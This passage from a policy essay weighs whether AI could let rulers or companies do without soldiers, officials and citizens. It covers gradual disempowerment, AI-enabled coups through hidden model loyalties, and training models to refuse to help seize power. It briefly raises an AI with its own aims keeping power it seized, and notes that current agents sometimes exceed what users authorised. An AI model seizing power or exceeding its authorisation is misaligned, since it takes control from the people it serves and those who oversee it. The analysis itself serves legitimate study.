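Oil wealth does not necessarily leave citizens poor. *Position* states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both spend heavily on health care, subsidies and government jobs for their citizens. But Saudis have no way to remove the king. Their situation resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people live well on what the state gives them but have little say in government.

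The comparison may still understate the effect of AI. An oil state needs an army, a police force and a civil service, and the Saudi royal family has good reason to keep them content. AI could remove the need for soldiers, police and officials as well as the need for taxes. No country has ever been in that position, so the history of oil states cannot show what would happen.

### Who would be left with power

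Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on coups, is not persuaded by the gradual version. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no value. But people would still own the AI companies and lead the governments. If AI systems do what those people want, he doubts that the president of the United States or the head of an AI company would let competition strip them of power. They are few enough to negotiate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson guesses that every human losing power, even though AI does as it is told, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with its own aims.

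One answer is that formal control can remain after real power is gone. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. English kings did not lose their powers unnoticed, however, which weakens the analogy. Parliament fought a civil war against one and executed him, and later drove another into exile.

A leader can lose control without anyone else taking it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence, even if the AI doesn't gain control itself. A president who approves thousands of AI-drafted decisions a day might have lost control in this way.

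Davidson still seems right that the gradual argument is much stronger for ordinary citizens than for those at the top, but the difference hardly matters to the people institutions harm.

#### Can people respond in time?

Davidson also thinks that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, and that we will understand it better once it begins. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, agrees that people will respond, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues and similar accounts for describing societies that move towards disaster without resisting, with every feedback making matters worse. People have organised against technologies that threatened them, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's employment protections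 may soften the shock, for example, so disempowerment is unlikely to be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

The writers' strike also shows that resistance is most effective before people lose their leverage, although that loss is what would provoke them to resist. Studios negotiated because they could not yet make films without writers. If studios had already replaced the writers, a strike would have put no pressure on them to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that agreements between states to share power after AGI are only feasible if governments make them beforehand, while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

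Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, much like the software delegates Andy Hall proposes. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that millions of agents with different goals would struggle to act together, while a corporation's agents would share the same goals. Individuals could fall further behind even as their own tools improved. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state whose purpose is to empower them, which is roughly what the dependence argument says they might lose.

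### Would AI make autocrats less secure?

Some political scientists expect AI to create new problems for dictators, including poor information. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma," in which frightened people hide what they think, so their data are less useful for training censorship software. In an experiment and in Chinese censorship data, AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people said what they really thought. More data did not easily fix this. The study predates today's language models, which are much better at interpreting hints and sarcasm, but no model can detect opinions that people never express.

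The other problem is enforcement, which Lian, in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026), calls AI's "last-mile problem". Surveillance can find a dissident, but someone still has to make the arrest, and a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI has already freed rulers from depending on people, but a weaker one to the claim that it could do so later, because robots could replace enforcers who might disobey.

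Rulers have hired foreign fighters for thousands of years to solve the same problem. Like machines, foreign fighters have no relatives in the crowd. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention foreign militias as well as live ammunition when they describe how Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI will depend on the AI and on whoever built it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their systems to seize power for them when they could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. An AI with aims of its own could then keep the power. Veitch (2025) goes too far in arguing, in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control because autonomous AI is escaping the reach of law altogether. Although a court cannot punish a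 program, it can punish the company that runs it, and a government can cut off a data centre's electricity. The commenter's narrower point about trust is sound, and it gives a cautious dictator a reason to keep some human soldiers.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies. Interviewed by Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts compares AI to social media, which helped people organise and helped governments repress them, depending on who used it better. Facial recognition seems to have favoured the police, at least in China before 2020.

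Even if AI makes dictators less secure, their subjects may not benefit. A ruler who fears a plot and cannot tell who is loyal may arrest more people, and the next ruler may inherit the same machines.

### How close are 2026 systems?

For office work, the third premise is becoming realistic. AI agents can now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and officials spend much of their day reading files, applying rules and writing letters. Robodebt took staff out of that work using only simple division. Today's systems could do far more of it, including the parts that used to require judgment, though they still make mistakes and sometimes go beyond what their users authorised.

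Automating physical force is further off. No army seems to have robots that can clear a crowded square, search a block of flats and hold a ministry overnight without people nearby. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using drones and ground robots but no infantry. Soldiers still steered the machines from a distance and could have refused, although an operator watching a screen may find it easier to obey than someone facing a crowd.

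Machines also need power stations, spare parts and chip factories, all of which still rely on skilled workers. Some of the leverage that soldiers and clerks lose may pass to these workers. But there are fewer of them, and they may have little in common with the people a government harms.

Institutions may be slow to use AI even when it works. Bullock and colleagues list the usual obstacles, such as old computer systems, untrained staff and public distrust. They also describe a test of fraud-detection software in a government tax department. The software identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

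Slow adoption of AI gives the public time, but it protects people unevenly. A tax office may take ten years to change its procedures, while Chinese police bought more facial recognition within three months of local unrest. Rulers who fear for their survival will probably automate the security services first, because their refusal to follow orders matters most. A coup that relies on exclusive access to an AI system or on the system's hidden loyalty might need only one company's best model, or a military that had already installed it, so it could happen before the rest of the government adopted AI.

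### Machines that refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to reject orders that would help someone seize power, no matter who gives them. Anthropic has adopted a version of this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

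If such training works, it could be more reliable than human conscience. Alpha's officers had to decide overnight, with their careers and families at stake, whereas a developer can test a model on thousands of imaginary coups beforehand. Because copies of one model tend to behave alike, 10,000 drones running the same model would probably refuse together, which scattered human soldiers rarely manage to do.

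The same uniformity is dangerous if the training fails. Anyone who removes the restriction from a model removes it from every copy. A government could also demand a version without the restriction or train its own model. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models. The Pentagon's objection to suppliers' limits also applies here.

Deciding what is lawful can be hard in the first hours of a coup. The Soviet plotters said that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice president was taking over, as the constitution allowed. A machine that followed the law would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was ill, perhaps from the officials who had cut off his telephones. A ruler with a compliant parliament can also change the law. China's law on ethnic unity is valid Chinese law, and a machine that followed the law would help enforce it.

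A rule that machines obey the law therefore needs limits on who can change the machines. Suppose one office can alter a military model, and plotters have an even chance of winning that office over. If the change also needed approval from a court, the legislature, an outside auditor and the developer, and the plotters had an even chance with each, their chance of winning over all five would be 3%. As with the 500 soldiers, that figure holds only if the five decide independently, so it would be unreliable in a country where one person appoints them all.
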